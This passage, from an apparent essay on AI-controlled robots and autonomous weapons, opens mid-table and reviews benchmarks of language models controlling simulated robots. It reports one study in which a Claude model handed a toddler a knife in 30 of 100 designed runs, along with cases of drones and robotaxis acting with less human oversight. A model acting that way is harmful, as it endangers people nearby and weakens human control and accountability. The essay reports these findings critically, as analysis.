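| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

DeepMind built that model for robots, but general-purpose models, which are mainly for text and images, have also begun to control them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that general-purpose models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. None could get a simulated humanoid up off the floor. Balancing it in real time would have taken about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while they waited. The models did much better at steering a four-legged robot when a separately trained controller handled the walking.

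In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) described a test in which models controlled the same type of humanoid, again in simulation, on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then repeated it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The test therefore required the quick learning that Brooks had found missing in 2018. In July, Berman and colleagues had already found that general models were improving quickly, if unevenly, at controlling robots, which is evidence against expecting robots to keep improving at their old pace. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reported that an OpenAI employee had got GPT-6 Astra to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and that it did this very well by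 the fifth try.

Handling objects is still the weak point. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* described a simulated contest in which four general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four lost to a specialised system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it too awkwardly to lift it until the testers told it to grip the handles. Brooks had made the same point with his grabber toy, that the hand may be good enough even when the robot doesn't know how to use it. But if robots lack knowledge, better AI might supply it sooner than he expects.

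A clumsy robot is not necessarily safe. A Roomba that bumps into someone's foot is harmless partly because it isn't holding anything. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so that rate is little evidence of how often this would happen in a real house.

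### Whether a person will stay in the loop

A weapon needs much less skill than a household robot because it is meant to do damage. When Ford asked Brooks about *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt people down, Brooks replied that this kind of thing was "very possible today" because it did not rely on AI.

Brooks also told Ford that a robot "could afford to shoot second", whereas a 19-year-old under fire in the dark could not. Gizmodo had attributed the same principle to Angle about ten years earlier, so the idea was probably common among iRobot's founders, and Gizmodo's paraphrase is a little easier to trust. But Brooks spoke of having "the system" shoot second and did not mention an operator. A robot with no human in the loop can also wait, so the principle is a reason to use robots but not a reason to keep a person in charge of them.

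There are better reasons to do that. Commanders do not want weapons that attack their own side, and somebody has to answer for an unlawful killing. US policy partly recognises this. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that selects its own targets can comply with it.

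Armies also have a reason to remove the human operator, because the enemy can jam the radio link the operator needs. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that pro-government forces in Libya had used several kinds of drone against retreating fighters in 2020. One was the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel described as able to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to authorise an attack.

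In Ukraine, where both sides heavily jam drone signals, many drones can now follow a target that the operator has picked and fly the last stretch alone. A person still makes the decision then. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that some Ukrainian drones had also attacked without human oversight, on a small scale, but it relied on their developer's word.

Large numbers of machines create a similar pressure. Waymo's taxis sometimes send a request for a person to confirm what they should do at a traffic light that has gone dark. When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals. Brooks described requests piling up until stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively", which in practice means sending fewer requests. An army with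 thousands of drones waiting for permission to fire would also be tempted to reduce the number of requests.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and asked others to do the same. Oreskovic (2022), in *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?*, connected the pledge with footage of a four-legged robot carrying an automatic rifle, apparently the work of someone in Russia. He wrote that the pledge's existence made him wonder whether he should be worried. He also noted that Boston Dynamics, whose board Angle has since joined, had once designed robots for the battlefield, as iRobot had. The pledge binds only its signatories, and in it they do not object to the weapons that governments already use. It also does not address human control of a robot that someone else has armed.

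Governments have not agreed even on that. The UN expert group that failed to meet in August 2017 met that November, and its talks continued for years. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. The expert group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text, and some of its members are already buying the drones.
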